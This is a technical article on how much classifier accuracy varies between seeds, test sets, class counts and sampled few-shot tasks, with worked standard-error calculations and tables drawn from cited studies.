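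With more than two classes, the probability that a network assigns to the correct class no longer follows from how often the networks disagree, so the expected variance is known only to be at least e/(Cm). For CIFAR-10, this limit corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.07 points, half the observed value. With its 200 classes, CUB-200-2011 has a limit of e/(200m), too low to be of much use.

### When there are few images per class

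CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and most small benchmarks have far fewer. When Jordan removed a fixed 80% of CIFAR-10's training images, average accuracy fell to 87.5%. Training on all the images but without random flips, shifts and blanked-out patches gave about the same accuracy, but 3.5 times as much variance between seeds as training on the reduced set. So a smaller training set doesn't necessarily increase variation between seeds more than other training changes do. The reduced set still had 1,000 images per class, though, so this may not hold for much smaller sets.

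Gwilliam and colleagues cut the CUB training set to between 1 and 10 photographs of each of its 200 species, and trained ten ResNet-50s on each of the ten subsets. Accuracy varied by several percentage points between runs on the same subset, and this variation shrank considerably as the number of photographs per species grew from 1 to 10.

Test-set noise can hardly explain a gap of that size. If a network had an independent 50% chance of classifying each of the 5,794 test images correctly, its accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.66 points, the largest that independent mistakes can produce. Ten such runs would typically span about two points. Real networks agree on many images, so noise would give them an even smaller range. The networks probably differed in true accuracy, unlike the fully trained networks on CIFAR-10. The published values appear only in a graph, so a more precise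 estimate isn't possible.

The experiment still doesn't measure the effect of which photographs are chosen for training, which is likely the largest source of variation at this size. It used one subset for each number of photographs, so all ten networks trained on the same pictures. Gwilliam and colleagues show six poses in which people photograph blue jays, and point out that five training pictures can't cover them all. With one picture per species, the choice of picture could easily matter more than the seed. The usual way to measure this effect is to resample the labelled data, which here would mean drawing many subsets.

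### Seed variation in recent fine-tuning

Most classifiers now start from a pretrained model, and several studies from 2026 report how much fine-tuning results vary between seeds. The table compares these with the experiments above. Changing the seed changes the classifier but not the test set, so independent mistakes alone can't produce more variance, on average, than the binomial formula predicts. A spread well above the binomial standard error therefore suggests that the classifiers differ in true accuracy, though they may also differ when the spread is smaller.

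Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition*, fine-tuned an image model that examines several close-ups of a picture, using about 30 training photographs per CUB species. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports results for a model trained on different shares of a pool of LLM-labelled rows. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a large language model to reason in Greek and scored it on 1,000 questions in mathematics, common sense and logic.

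| Experiment | Training examples | Test examples | Seeds | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | Binomial standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 50,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Jordan, BERT-Base, sentence pairs | 3,668 | 1,725 | 1,000 | 0.80 | at most 1.2 |
| Jordan, BERT-Large, sentence pairs | 3,668 | 1,725 | 1,000 | 2.24 | at most 1.2 |
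| Li and colleagues, CUB birds | 5,994 | 5,794 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* | 20% of the pool | 1,065 | 2 | 1.59 | 1.23 |
| *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* | 50% of the pool | 1,065 | 2 | 0.73 | 1.10 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos, Greek reasoning | 59,107 | 1,000 | 3 | 4.4 | about 1.7 |

The last binomial figure is half of the ±3.4 points that Kirouane and Petrocheilos give for sampling error, assuming that this is a 95% margin. Their score is also an average over three subjects, and the logic score is a class-by-class average, so the comparison is rough.

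The bird result resembles the CIFAR-10 result, in that accuracy varies less between seeds than it would from test-set noise. However, Li and colleagues kept the version of each model that scored best on the evaluation images, which raises the scores and may change their spread.

For the model trained on labelled rows, scores varied less between seeds as the training data grew. With the full pool, all four seeds scored between 86.8% and 86.9%. This fits the idea that small training sets make results less stable, but two seeds are very weak evidence. If scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 1.59 points from two runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.7 to about 50 points.

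The three Greek runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, an example of unstable fine-tuning despite plenty of data. Most of the drop in the second run came from logic, where it scored 35.6 while the other two scored above 50, and 41% of its answers lacked the final line that the scoring program looks for, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. So the seed changed how the model answered as well as, or perhaps more than, its ability to solve the problems. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that about one run in three may fail like this, but that is a guess from three runs. Their interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

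Outside classification, test set size can be an equally poor guide to how stable a score is. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapted a vision-language model to detect objects from a few examples, using three seeds per dataset. Across eight datasets, the standard deviation between seeds averaged 28% of the score, with a range of 12% to 43%. The dataset with the most test images (500) had one of the largest relative spreads, and the one with the fewest (34) had the smallest. The score is average precision, which combines how many objects the model finds with how many of its detections are right, so the binomial formula doesn't apply.

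## What the number of classes changes

Synthetic Control has six classes and CUB-200-2011 has 200, but the binomial standard error of accuracy does not depend on the class count, because each test example is scored only as right or wrong. A classifier with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 0.53 points on 5,794 randomly drawn test images, whether it chooses from two labels or 200. The class count does affect how quickly the best score becomes inflated when a test set is reused to choose between classifiers. For a single classifier, the class count matters because it changes what a score means and how many examples each class gets.

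### Chance accuracy

Random guessing among C equally common classes is right 1/C of the time on average, which is 50% with two classes, 20% with Beef's five and 0.5% with the 200 bird species. An accuracy of 60% is therefore close to guessing on a two-class problem but far above it on the bird dataset.

On a small test set, random guessing can score well above 1/C, where C is the number of classes. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide for psychiatric brain imaging, cites work by Combrisson and Jerbi in which classifiers reached 70% accuracy on two-class problems whose labels carried no information. Under the binomial distribution, random guessing on BirdChicken, a two-class dataset with 20 test examples, has a 5.8% chance of getting at least 14 (70%) right.

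*From pronounced to imagined*, a study that decodes words from electrical brain recordings, uses the same distribution to set the score a decoder must exceed to beat chance. That score is 47 right out of 80 (58.75%) for two words and 49 out of 200 (24.5%) for five words. Matching it isn't enough, because a guesser gets 47 or more out of 80 about 7% of the time. With many classes, a very low score can pass such a test. Three right answers out of 80 would be enough if there were 200 equally common classes.

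When classes differ in size, always predicting the most common one is more accurate than guessing at random. According to Gay and Lemaire, the smaller class makes up 10.6% of Wafer, a two-class dataset in the UCR archive, so a classifier that never predicts that class has an accuracy of 89.4%.

A common remedy is to rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1:

(A − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

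where A₀ is the accuracy of guessing. With equally common classes, an accuracy of 60% becomes 0.20 for two classes, 0.50 for five and 0.598 for 200. Cohen's kappa, the best-known version, works out A₀ from how often each class occurs and how often the classifier predicts it. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) argues that this removes the differences between datasets, so that kappa can compare two models on two different problems.

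*Accuracy Measures for the Comparison of Classifiers* (2012) points out that lucky guesses depend on how each algorithm works, so no single model of chance suits all of them. Correcting for chance rescales accuracy A to (A − A₀)/(1 − A₀), where A₀ is the accuracy expected by chance. If A₀ depends only on the true class shares, every method on a dataset gets the same adjustment, so their ranking can't change. Rescaling also magnifies the standard error, by a factor of two for a balanced two-class problem.

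Chance accuracy explains only a small part of why one problem is harder than another. Gwilliam and colleagues trained ten ResNet-50s on each of five image datasets. The networks averaged 89.9% on 196 models of car, 84.6% on 100 types of aircraft, 82.2% on 120 breeds of dog, 81.5% on the 200 CUB birds and 78.6% on NABirds, which has 555 classes of North American birds. Random guessing would give at most 1% accuracy on any of these, so rescaling to correct for it changes the averages by less than 0.2 points. The car dataset has almost twice as many classes as the aircraft dataset but was still easier.

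### Fewer examples in each class

If the dataset size stays fixed, adding classes leaves fewer training examples for each. CUB has 5,994 training photographs, about 30 for each of its 200 species. Split between two classes, they would give 2,997 each. *Large-Language Memorization During the Classification of United States Supreme Court Cases* (2025) sorted court cases into 15 categories and then into 279, using the same models and training settings. Performance dropped sharply with 279 categories, which the study attributes partly to having fewer cases per category. The finer categories were probably also harder to tell apart, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of having less data for each.

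Gwilliam and colleagues cut the CUB training set in several ways, giving some species more photographs than others. Two of these subsets had 3,500 photographs each, but one had 15 to 20 per species and the other had 5 to 30. Accuracy was almost 4 points higher with the more even subset. Across all the subsets, differences in accuracy between species and between runs shrank more consistently as the smallest class grew than as the total did.

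In a test set of fixed size, the number of test examples per class also falls as the number of classes grows. The table gives standard errors for a true accuracy of 80%, first for the whole test set and then for a single class.

| Benchmark | Classes | Test examples in the class | Standard error, overall (points) | Standard error, one class (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beef | 5 | 6 | 7.3 | 16.3 |
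| DiatomSizeReduction, rarest class | 4 | 33 | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| StarLightCurves, average class | 3 | 2,745 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| CUB-200-2011, typical species | 200 | 30 | 0.53 | 7.3 |
| ImageNet (validation images) | 1,000 | 50 | 0.18 | 5.7 |

If a classifier labels 40 of an ImageNet class's 50 images correctly, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy on that class runs from 67% to 89%. The first ImageNet challenge, which Berg, Li and Deng (2010) describe in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2010*, had 150,000 test images, an average of 150 per class. With 150 images, the standard error at 80% accuracy is still 3.3 points.

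Rankings of classes from easiest to hardest are especially misleading. If a classifier had a true accuracy of 80% on every one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, test-set noise alone would typically make the worst class score about 60% and the best about 96%. Large differences can still be real. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) altered ImageNet pictures and measured how much accuracy CLIP, a model that matches images to text, lost on each class. One class lost an average of about 5 points across most of the alterations, but almost 30 from a change of scale. If each class accuracy comes from 50 images, noise could easily explain a 5-point loss from any single alteration, but not a 30-point loss.

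Beleites and colleagues recommend 75 to 100 independent test cases for each class of interest. For CUB's 200 classes, that would mean 15,000 to 20,000 test photographs, about three times as many as it has.

### Balanced accuracy and its standard error

Overall accuracy can hide a class that the classifier handles badly. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) works through a three-class example with 100 cases, of which the classifier gets 80 right. It finds only half the cases of the third class, and the average of the three per-class accuracies is 74.4%. This average is the balanced accuracy, also called macro-averaged accuracy or macro recall:

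B̂ = (1/C) Σ k_c / m_c

where class c has m_c test examples, of which the classifier gets k_c right.

With C classes, guessing without looking at the example gives an expected balanced accuracy of exactly 1/C, regardless of how imbalanced the classes are or which labels the guesser favours. *Affective Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2020) recommends balanced accuracy partly for this reason. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) calls such a metric strictly chance-corrected. The paper's stronger criterion, complete chance correction, also requires the guesser's expected score to be the same for every number of classes, as it is for kappa.

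Balanced accuracy is often noisier than plain accuracy. The accuracy of class c has the binomial variance A_c(1 − A_c)/m_c, where A_c is the classifier's true accuracy on that class. The classes have separate test examples, so these variances add, and dividing the sum of the class accuracies by C divides its variance by C²:

Var(B̂) = (1/C²) Σ A_c(1 − A_c) / m_c

If a classifier is right 90% of the time on each of two classes, with 10 and 990 test examples, the variance of its balanced accuracy is (0.09/10 + 0.09/990)/4 = 0.00227. This gives a standard error of 4.8 points, compared with 0.95 points for plain accuracy on the same 1,000 examples. The ten examples of the rare class determine half of the balanced accuracy, so each one moves it by 5 points.

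If every class has the same true accuracy, the formula amounts to replacing m with an effective test size of

C² / Σ (1/m_c)

which equals m when the classes are the same size and is smaller otherwise. For the 10 and 990 examples it is 39.6. *Towards computational fluorescence microscopy* (2018), which predicts properties of tumours from microscope images, derives the same quantity for two classes from a bound on how far balanced accuracy can stray. DiatomSizeReduction's test classes have 33, 92, 94 and 87 examples, so its 306 test examples are worth 253. That is a small loss, and for most moderately uneven test sets the extra noise is modest.

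Intervals for balanced accuracy are less reliable than those for plain accuracy. In the example with 10 and 990, the classifier gets all ten rare examples right on 35% of test sets. The estimated variance for the rare class is then zero, and the estimated standard error of the balanced accuracy falls from 4.8 points to 0.5. The measured balanced accuracy will be about 95%, with an interval of roughly 94% to 96%, although the true value is 90%. Bootstrapping doesn't fix this either.

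In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) tested how often bootstrap intervals contain a model's true score. They took the outputs of 19 models on 12 medical image classification tasks with two to six classes, fitted a smooth distribution to each model's outputs, and treated that distribution as the truth. They then drew thousands of artificial test sets from it and computed the intervals. Intervals for plain accuracy needed about 50 test cases to contain the true score 94% of the time, while those for balanced accuracy needed about three times as many. With 50 cases, 18 of the 23 worst failures for balanced accuracy came from datasets with uneven class sizes.

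The intervals for balanced accuracy weren't consistently wider than those for plain accuracy, although under the formula, they should be when classes are very uneven. This may be partly because not all the datasets had very uneven classes. The fault just described may also have contributed, since an interval that leaves out a rare class's uncertainty is too narrow.

*Affective Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a Bayesian alternative that uses each class's test results to estimate a probability distribution for its true accuracy, then combines these into a distribution for the average. With a uniform starting distribution, a class with ten right out of ten still has substantial probability on true accuracies below 100%. In the example above, the 95% interval for balanced accuracy would run from roughly 81% to 95%, which includes the true 90%.

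### Do many classes average out training luck?

With few training examples per class, whether a class's examples cover its range of appearances depends on chance. Under optimistic assumptions, this matters less when there are many classes. Suppose the accuracy on each class has a standard deviation of 15 points over different training sets, and the classes vary independently. If the classes are equally large, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, so its standard deviation is 15/√C, where C is the number of classes. That is 7.5 points with four classes, 4.7 with ten and 1.1 with 200. CUB, which has 200 bird species, would then be a fairly stable benchmark of methods even with a handful of photographs per species.

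The independence assumption is weak because all the classes share one classifier. If their accuracies are correlated, part of the variance doesn't average out, just as with repeated runs that share a training set. With 200 classes, a correlation of 0.05 raises the standard deviation from 1.1 points to 3.5, and adding more classes could not bring it below 3.4. Such a correlation could arise if some training runs went badly for every class, or if some draws of training photographs taught the network better general features than others.

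Confusion between similar classes can also make their accuracies negatively correlated. The common tern and the elegant tern, two CUB species, are easy to confuse. If a training set makes a network predict "common tern" more often, its accuracy on common terns rises and its accuracy on elegant terns falls. The two changes partly cancel, so overall accuracy varies less than it would if the class accuracies were independent. But a training set with unusually clear pictures of both birds would raise both accuracies, so the correlation between similar classes can be positive or negative.

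The per-class results of Gwilliam and colleagues allow a partial test. Across ten identically trained networks on CUB, the standard deviation of a species' accuracy averaged 4.0 points, or little more than one of the roughly 29 test photographs per species. If the 200 species varied independently, overall accuracy would have a standard deviation of at least 4.0/√200 = 0.28 points between runs. Li and colleagues found 0.35 points between seeds on CUB, which is compatible with this estimate, although they used a different model and only three runs.

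It looks less plausible that species vary independently on the subsets with 1 to 10 photographs per species, where overall accuracy varied by several points between runs. A range of three points over ten runs implies a standard deviation of about one point. If species varied independently, each one's accuracy would typically have to vary by about 14 points to produce that. This is possible with a single photograph per species, but it seems likelier that some runs were better or worse across many species at once.

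Accuracy on individual classes can change a lot while overall accuracy barely moves. Among ten ResNet-50s trained on NABirds with the same procedure and images, one network was 35 points more accurate than another on some classes. Large differences were bound to appear, because comparing 45 pairs of networks on 555 classes gives about 25,000 differences. A 35-point change in one class moves the average over 555 classes by only 0.06 points. The seed therefore matters much more to someone who wants to identify one particular species than to someone who reads the overall score.

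These experiments all held the training images fixed, so they don't directly measure the 15 points in the optimist's argument. The CUB results include a similar figure, a standard deviation of 15.4 points across the 2,000 class accuracies from ten networks and 200 species. Most of that variance comes from differences between species that persisted over all ten runs, and less than a tenth comes from variation between runs. The networks got no more than 60% of the photographs right for 25 species, while most species scored above the average. Dividing 15.4 by √200 therefore gives an idea of how much the average depends on which 200 species are in the benchmark, rather than how much it would change with a new training set.

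### Splits that ignore class proportions

A stratified split keeps each class's proportion the same in the training and test sets, while a purely random split leaves these proportions to chance. Gay and Lemaire criticise the UCR archive for including splits that aren't stratified, which they say make some problems needlessly difficult.

Their most striking case is DiatomSizeReduction, whose four classes have 1, 6, 5 and 4 training examples. A stratified split of the same 322 algae would have 2, 5, 5 and 4. The difference is only one example, but it matters a lot because the rare class makes up 10.8% of the score. Random splitting can do worse, because about 16% of random draws of 16 algae would contain no member of the rare class. A classifier trained on such a draw could not score above 89%.

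Another case is SonyAIRobotSurface1, which has two classes. The first class makes up 30% of the training set (6 of 20 examples) but 57% of the test set (343 of 601). Only about 1.5% of random draws would contain so few examples of that class, but with 85 datasets in the archive, it would not be surprising if at least one split were this uneven by chance.

Having few examples per class hurts some methods more than others. Gay and Lemaire note that a nearest-neighbour rule can still find a good match in a class with few examples, while methods that estimate how common each class is, such as naive Bayes and decision trees, often fail on rare classes. Among the eleven time-series classifiers they list, an improved version of naive Bayes has an average rank of 3.4 on the ten datasets with at least 1,000 training examples but 6.4 over all 85. This is consistent with their argument, but smaller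 training sets may also have hurt the method for other reasons.

With the same average number of examples per class, a random training set is more likely to miss a class entirely when there are more classes. Suppose someone randomly draws an average of five training examples per class from a large pool in which all classes are equally common. The chance that at least one class gets no examples is about 1% with four classes and about 74% with 200.

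Stratifying removes this source of variation in A(S), and it also reduces test-set noise slightly. If each class has a fixed share of the test examples, the variance of measured accuracy is

( A(1 − A) − V ) / m

where V is the variance of the true class accuracies around A. For the ResNet-50s on CUB, V corresponds to a spread of about 14 points once the noise in each class's score is taken out. The standard error falls from 0.51 points to 0.48.

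Whether a benchmark should use stratified training sets depends on how people will collect their data. A biologist who trains a method on the first 16 algae from a pond can't choose how many of each kind turn up, so stratified training sets would understate how much her results could vary. They would be the right model for someone who collects a set number of examples of each class.

### Classes as a sample

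A benchmark's classes are usually a selection from many possible ones. Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, give the example of Caltech-256, an image collection whose categories came from keywords that students proposed. If CUB's 200 species were a random sample of all bird species, the standard error from the choice of species and their test photographs would be about 15.4/√200 = 1.1 points, twice that from test-set noise alone. Few-shot benchmarks deliberately draw a random sample of new classes for every task.

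With very few classes, accuracy can depend heavily on which classes are chosen. *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026) trained a classifier on randomly chosen digits, with a new choice for each of four seeds. Accuracy varied by ±7.2 points with two digits and by ±1.4 points with all ten, where every seed used the same digits.

Average accuracy also falls as classes are added, since each one is another chance to be wrong. Zheng and colleagues derive how fast it falls. They assume that the classes are independent random draws from a large population, and that the classifier scores each class without reference to the others and then picks the highest score. A face recogniser that compares a new photograph with one stored photograph per person works this way.

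For a given test example, let u be the probability that its correct class outscores one randomly drawn wrong class. With C classes there are C − 1 wrong ones, and the correct class has to beat them all. Because they are independent draws, this has probability u^(C−1). Averaging over test examples gives

expected accuracy with C classes = E[ u^(C−1) ]

The original theorem states this as an integral. *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes* (Slavutsky and Benjamini, 2020) shows that the two forms are equivalent. For a classifier that scores at random, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the formula gives the chance accuracy, 1/C.

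Accuracy on a few classes doesn't determine accuracy on many. Let u be the probability that a classifier scores an example's correct class above a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose one classifier has u = 0.95 for every example, while another has u = 1 for 90% of examples and u = 0.5 for the rest. Both are right 95% of the time with two classes. The first falls to 63% with ten classes and 0.6% with 100, while the second stays at about 90%. Forecasting accuracy on more classes therefore requires the whole distribution of u.

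Zheng and colleagues estimate that distribution from how accuracy changes over smaller subsets of the available classes. They tested the method on 400 characters of Telugu, a script of southern India, with 50 training and 50 test images per character. The table shows, in percent, the accuracy of three classifiers and the predictions for 400 characters.

| Classifier | Measured, 100 classes | Measured, 400 classes | Predicted for 400 from 100 | Predicted for 400 from 20 |
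|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep neural network | 99.1 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 96.1 |
| Logistic regression | 84.9 | 71.1 | 72.1 | 88.2 |
| Support vector machine | 75.8 | 54.5 | 59.7 | 67.3 |

Each character kept its 50 training images, so fewer examples per class can't explain the losses. The drop in chance accuracy, from 1% with 100 classes to 0.25% with 400, is also too small to explain them. Rescaling for chance, as kappa does, leaves logistic regression's 14-point drop almost unchanged, which is the clearest evidence that kappa doesn't make problems with different numbers of classes comparable.

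The neural network lost half a point and the support vector machine lost 21 points, so the gap between two methods on 100 classes may be a poor predictor of the gap on 400. In *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?*, Deng, Berg and colleagues (2010) likewise warned that findings about the relative performance of classifiers on a couple of hundred categories might not hold for many more.

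The predictions from 100 classes were off by no more than about 5 points for all three classifiers, although none of them scores each class separately as the theory requires. From 20 classes, the prediction for logistic regression was 17 points too high. Each prediction came from a single draw of classes, so the table can't show how much of the error was due to which classes were drawn.

Zheng and colleagues repeated the draw, using many random subsets of people to predict a face recogniser's accuracy on 1,672 people. The typical error of their method fell from 11.3 points with 100 people to 5.0 with 400. An older method that Kay and colleagues devised for brain scans had smaller errors, of 5.3 and 2.4 points. It estimates u separately for each test example and raises the estimate to the power C − 1. This tends to bias the result, because an unbiased estimate of u doesn't give an unbiased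 estimate of its powers.

Slavutsky and Benjamini trained a small neural network to estimate u from the classifier's scores, while requiring the estimates to reproduce the accuracies already observed on smaller sets of classes. Over 50 random draws of starting classes, its errors were 18% smaller than the regression method's on photographs of objects, 32% smaller on faces and 22% smaller on brain scans. The older method still had smaller errors on faces. They also found that the choice of starting classes added considerable noise. If the starting classes are unusually easy to tell apart, no method can recover the accuracy a typical set would give.

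Benchmark designers often add classes by splitting broad categories into narrower ones, such as "birds" into species, rather than by drawing new classes at random. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't fit this kind of growth. Two species of tern are much easier to confuse than two randomly chosen bird species, so accuracy would probably fall faster than the formula predicts.

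## Few-shot evaluation over many sampled tasks

In few-shot learning, a method must classify new examples after seeing only a handful of labelled ones from each class. Its accuracy can vary a lot depending on which examples it sees, so researchers rarely report the result of a single draw. They draw hundreds of small classification problems, called tasks or episodes, from one larger dataset and report the average accuracy.

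*Meta-learning algorithms for Few-Shot Computer Vision* (Bennequin, 2019) gives the example of a task with three dog breeds and two labelled photographs of each. This is a 3-way 2-shot task, where "way" is the number of classes and "shot" is the number of labelled training examples per class. The training images form the support set, and the images to classify form the query set. A 5-way 1-shot task with 15 query images per class has 5 classes (C = 5), 5 support images (n = 5) and 75 query images (m = 75).

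Five images are too few to train a large network, so most methods start from a network already trained on many images of other classes. Mini-ImageNet, a common benchmark, has 100 classes of 600 images each. Researchers use 64 classes for the initial training and 16 for tuning, and draw the test tasks from the remaining 20.

### How much one draw matters

Bontonou, Béthune and Gripon (2020), in *Predicting the Accuracy of a Few-Shot Classifier*, solved 10,000 random 5-way 5-shot tasks from mini-ImageNet with the same pretrained network and simple classifier. Accuracy ranged from 55.6% to 98%.

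They then looked for the cause, using 250 test images per task. Across random tasks, accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.85 points. When they kept the classes and redrew the images, the standard deviation averaged 2.02 points. When they kept each class's training images and redrew the classes, it averaged 4.37. So the choice of classes mattered more than the choice of images. For instance, the network tended to confuse mammals with each other, so a task with several mammals was hard whichever images it used.

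The choice of training images may account for even less than the 2.02 points, because redrawing the images also changed the test set. A test set of 250 images alone gives a standard error of 1.9 points at 90% accuracy and 2.5 points at 80%. But the 4.37 points look too low. Redrawing the images adds a variance of about 4 (2.02 squared), so fixing the training images should reduce the total variance of 34 to no less than 30, a standard deviation of 5.5 points.

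With one shot, an unlucky training set can lower accuracy far more. Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021), in *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, searched for the worst and best training images in each task. They set aside 400 candidate images and 200 test images per class. To find the worst images, they started with a random image for each class, tried all 400 candidates for the first class, kept the one that gave the lowest accuracy, and moved on to the next class. In one task, the first candidate photograph of a snail gave 73.5% accuracy and the worst gave 53.8%. Replacing the red pepper image as well lowered accuracy to 37%, and replacing the images for all five classes lowered it to 2.9%.

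The table shows the results for one method, MetaOptNet-SVM, on five-class tasks from CIFAR-FS, a few-shot benchmark of small photographs.

| Shots | Worst images found (%) | Random images, average (%) | Best images found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 70.8 | 87.7 |
| 5 | 14.9 | 84.0 | 93.4 |
| 10 | 22.2 | 87.1 | 93.6 |

Random guessing would give 20% accuracy. The worst images mostly looked like ordinary members of their classes, so a person labelling them would probably not notice a problem. However, the search picked out extremes from about ten trillion ways to choose one of 400 images for each of five classes, so the table shows which results are possible, not how likely they are.

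### The standard procedure

The usual evaluation has five steps:

1. Choose C classes at random from the benchmark's test classes, usually five.
2. From each class, choose s training images and q other images for testing. Usually s is 1 or 5 and q is 15.
3. Adapt the method to the C × s training images and record its accuracy on the C × q test images.
4. Put all the images back, and repeat until there are T tasks, commonly 600.
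5. Report the average of the T accuracies, ± 1.96σ/√T, where σ is their standard deviation.

The average estimates the method's expected accuracy at a given number of shots, averaged over choices of classes as well as images. The confidence interval is for this average, and a single task's accuracy can be far outside it. *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2019) reports 59.62% ± 0.66 for fine-tuning over 1,000 one-shot tasks from mini-ImageNet. Multiplying 0.66 by √1000/1.96 gives a standard deviation between tasks of 10.6 points, so about a third of tasks would have accuracies below 49% or above 70%. Noise from using only 75 test images has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. Subtracting its variance leaves a standard deviation of about 9 points from the choice of classes and training images. With five shots, the standard deviation between tasks is 7.6 points, or about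 6 after the same subtraction.

The paper encourages researchers to report this standard deviation alongside the interval. Readers then need to know which of the two a ± figure represents. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, give ±10.85 for one method and ±0.71 for another in the same column of results. The first is probably a standard deviation between tasks and the second a 95% interval for the average.

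Accuracy varies less between tasks that have more classes. *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification* also reports results on one-shot tasks from ImageNet-21k, which has over 20,000 classes. Its intervals imply that the standard deviation of accuracy between tasks is 8.5 points with five classes and 2.0 points with 160. This supports the idea that luck partly averages out over many classes.

Average accuracy over hundreds of sampled tasks gives only a rough idea of how well a method will do on one particular task, such as a hospital's or a biologist's single small labelled dataset. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Shimabucoro, Hospedales and Gouk (2023) tested ways of estimating accuracy on a single task from its few labelled examples. In the 2024 journal version, they conclude that current estimation methods can't measure this accuracy reliably, but are good enough for choosing between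 few-shot methods for a given task.

### Closed and open intervals

Each task draws from the full set of test images, so different tasks share images. DTD, a collection of texture photographs, has 840 images in its test classes. A 5-way 5-shot task with 15 queries per class uses 100 images, so 600 tasks use each image about 71 times on average. Drawing 60,000 tasks instead would make the interval ten times narrower, but the tasks would still use the same 840 images.

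Few-shot tasks sampled from one dataset pose the same problem as repeated training runs that share a training set. If the accuracies on two tasks have correlation ρ, and σ is the standard deviation of accuracy across tasks, then averaging over more tasks still leaves a variance of about ρσ², which the usual confidence interval omits. For one method on DTD, the interval of ±0.52 points over 600 tasks implies a σ of about 6.5 points. A correlation of 0.05 would then leave a standard error of about 1.5 points however many tasks were sampled, while the usual calculation gives 0.27.

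Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled It Again*, call the usual interval closed because it accounts only for the chance involved in sampling tasks from the same images. An open interval also accounts for the chance involved in collecting the images, so it applies to new datasets from the same source. To calculate an open interval, they sample tasks without reusing images until too few classes have enough images left for another task. When this gives few tasks, they use a multiplier larger than 1.96, such as 2.36 for the eight tasks that DTD allows.

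They compared the two intervals on nine image datasets, using CLIP and DINO, a network trained on unlabeled images. Each task had five classes, with five shots and 15 queries per class, and the closed intervals used 600 tasks. The table shows some results for CLIP with logistic regression, a simple classifier trained on the network's output.

| Dataset | Test images | Most tasks without reuse | Closed interval (%) | Open interval (%) |
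|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 840 | 8 | 79.59 ± 0.52 | 84.00 ± 4.50 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | 15 | 75.79 ± 0.85 | 69.90 ± 5.59 |
| CUB (birds) | 1,770 | 17 | 96.85 ± 0.28 | 97.24 ± 1.88 |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 13,180 | 131 | 90.55 ± 0.49 | 91.04 ± 0.89 |
| Traffic Signs | 39,252 | 392 | 82.99 ± 0.87 | 77.02 ± 0.92 |
| Quickdraw (drawings) | 7,710,295 | 77,102 | 75.79 ± 0.66 | 75.54 ± 0.36 |

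On DTD the open interval is almost nine times as wide as the closed one. On Quickdraw it is only about half as wide, because it uses more tasks. Its width corresponds to about 2,000 tasks, so Lafargue and colleagues presumably stopped long before the images ran out. Six hundred tasks would hardly ever reuse any of Quickdraw's 7.7 million images, so the closed interval there is close to what an open interval for 600 tasks would be. Over all the results in their table, open intervals are on average about four times as wide as closed ones. (A sentence in the paper has the comparison the wrong way round, with closed intervals 3.8 times larger.)

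The Traffic Signs accuracies also differ by 6 points, far outside either interval, although both come from the same images. This is probably because some signs have many more photographs than others. The standard procedure samples every class equally often, whereas sampling without replacement uses up the small classes first and continues with the large ones. When class sizes are uneven, the two procedures therefore estimate different averages, much as plain and balanced accuracy do.

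### What the intervals do to comparisons

Lafargue and colleagues combined CLIP and DINO with three ways of adapting to the training images, which gives 15 pairs of methods on each dataset and 135 comparisons in all. They counted a comparison as conclusive if the two methods' intervals didn't overlap. Closed intervals gave 114 conclusive comparisons, and open intervals gave 57. When they used the differences between the two methods' accuracies on the same disjoint tasks, 94 were conclusive. This paired comparison is more sensitive because tasks that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. On Traffic Signs, for example, two methods' accuracies had a correlation of 0.675 across tasks.

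The paired comparison therefore did not support at least 20 of the 114 conclusions drawn from closed intervals, even though it was the more sensitive of the two open approaches. Researchers who read a closed interval as evidence about new data would have drawn too many conclusions.

The paired comparison reversed one result, on Traffic Signs. With the nearest-centroid rule, which chooses the class whose average training image is closest, closed intervals favoured fine-tuned DINO over CLIP, but the paired comparison significantly favoured CLIP. Lafargue and colleagues take this to mean that a method can win on a particular dataset but lose on the wider population it came from. That seems doubtful, because both results came from the same photographs. The different mix of classes is a more likely explanation, since with logistic regression too, CLIP is behind DINO in the standard procedure but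 ahead when images are never reused.

### Queries per task or more tasks

When tasks can't share images, using more test images per task leaves fewer tasks. With M images in total, there are about M/(C(q + s)) tasks. The variance of one task's accuracy is w/(Cq) + V. Here w is the average of a(1 − a), where a is the true accuracy on one class, and V is the variance in true accuracy between tasks. Dividing by the number of tasks gives

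Var(Ā) = (q + s)(w/q + CV) / M

With few queries, test-set noise dominates. With many, there are too few tasks to average out the differences between them. Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on q, CVq and sw/q, and their sum is smallest when

q = √( sw / (CV) )

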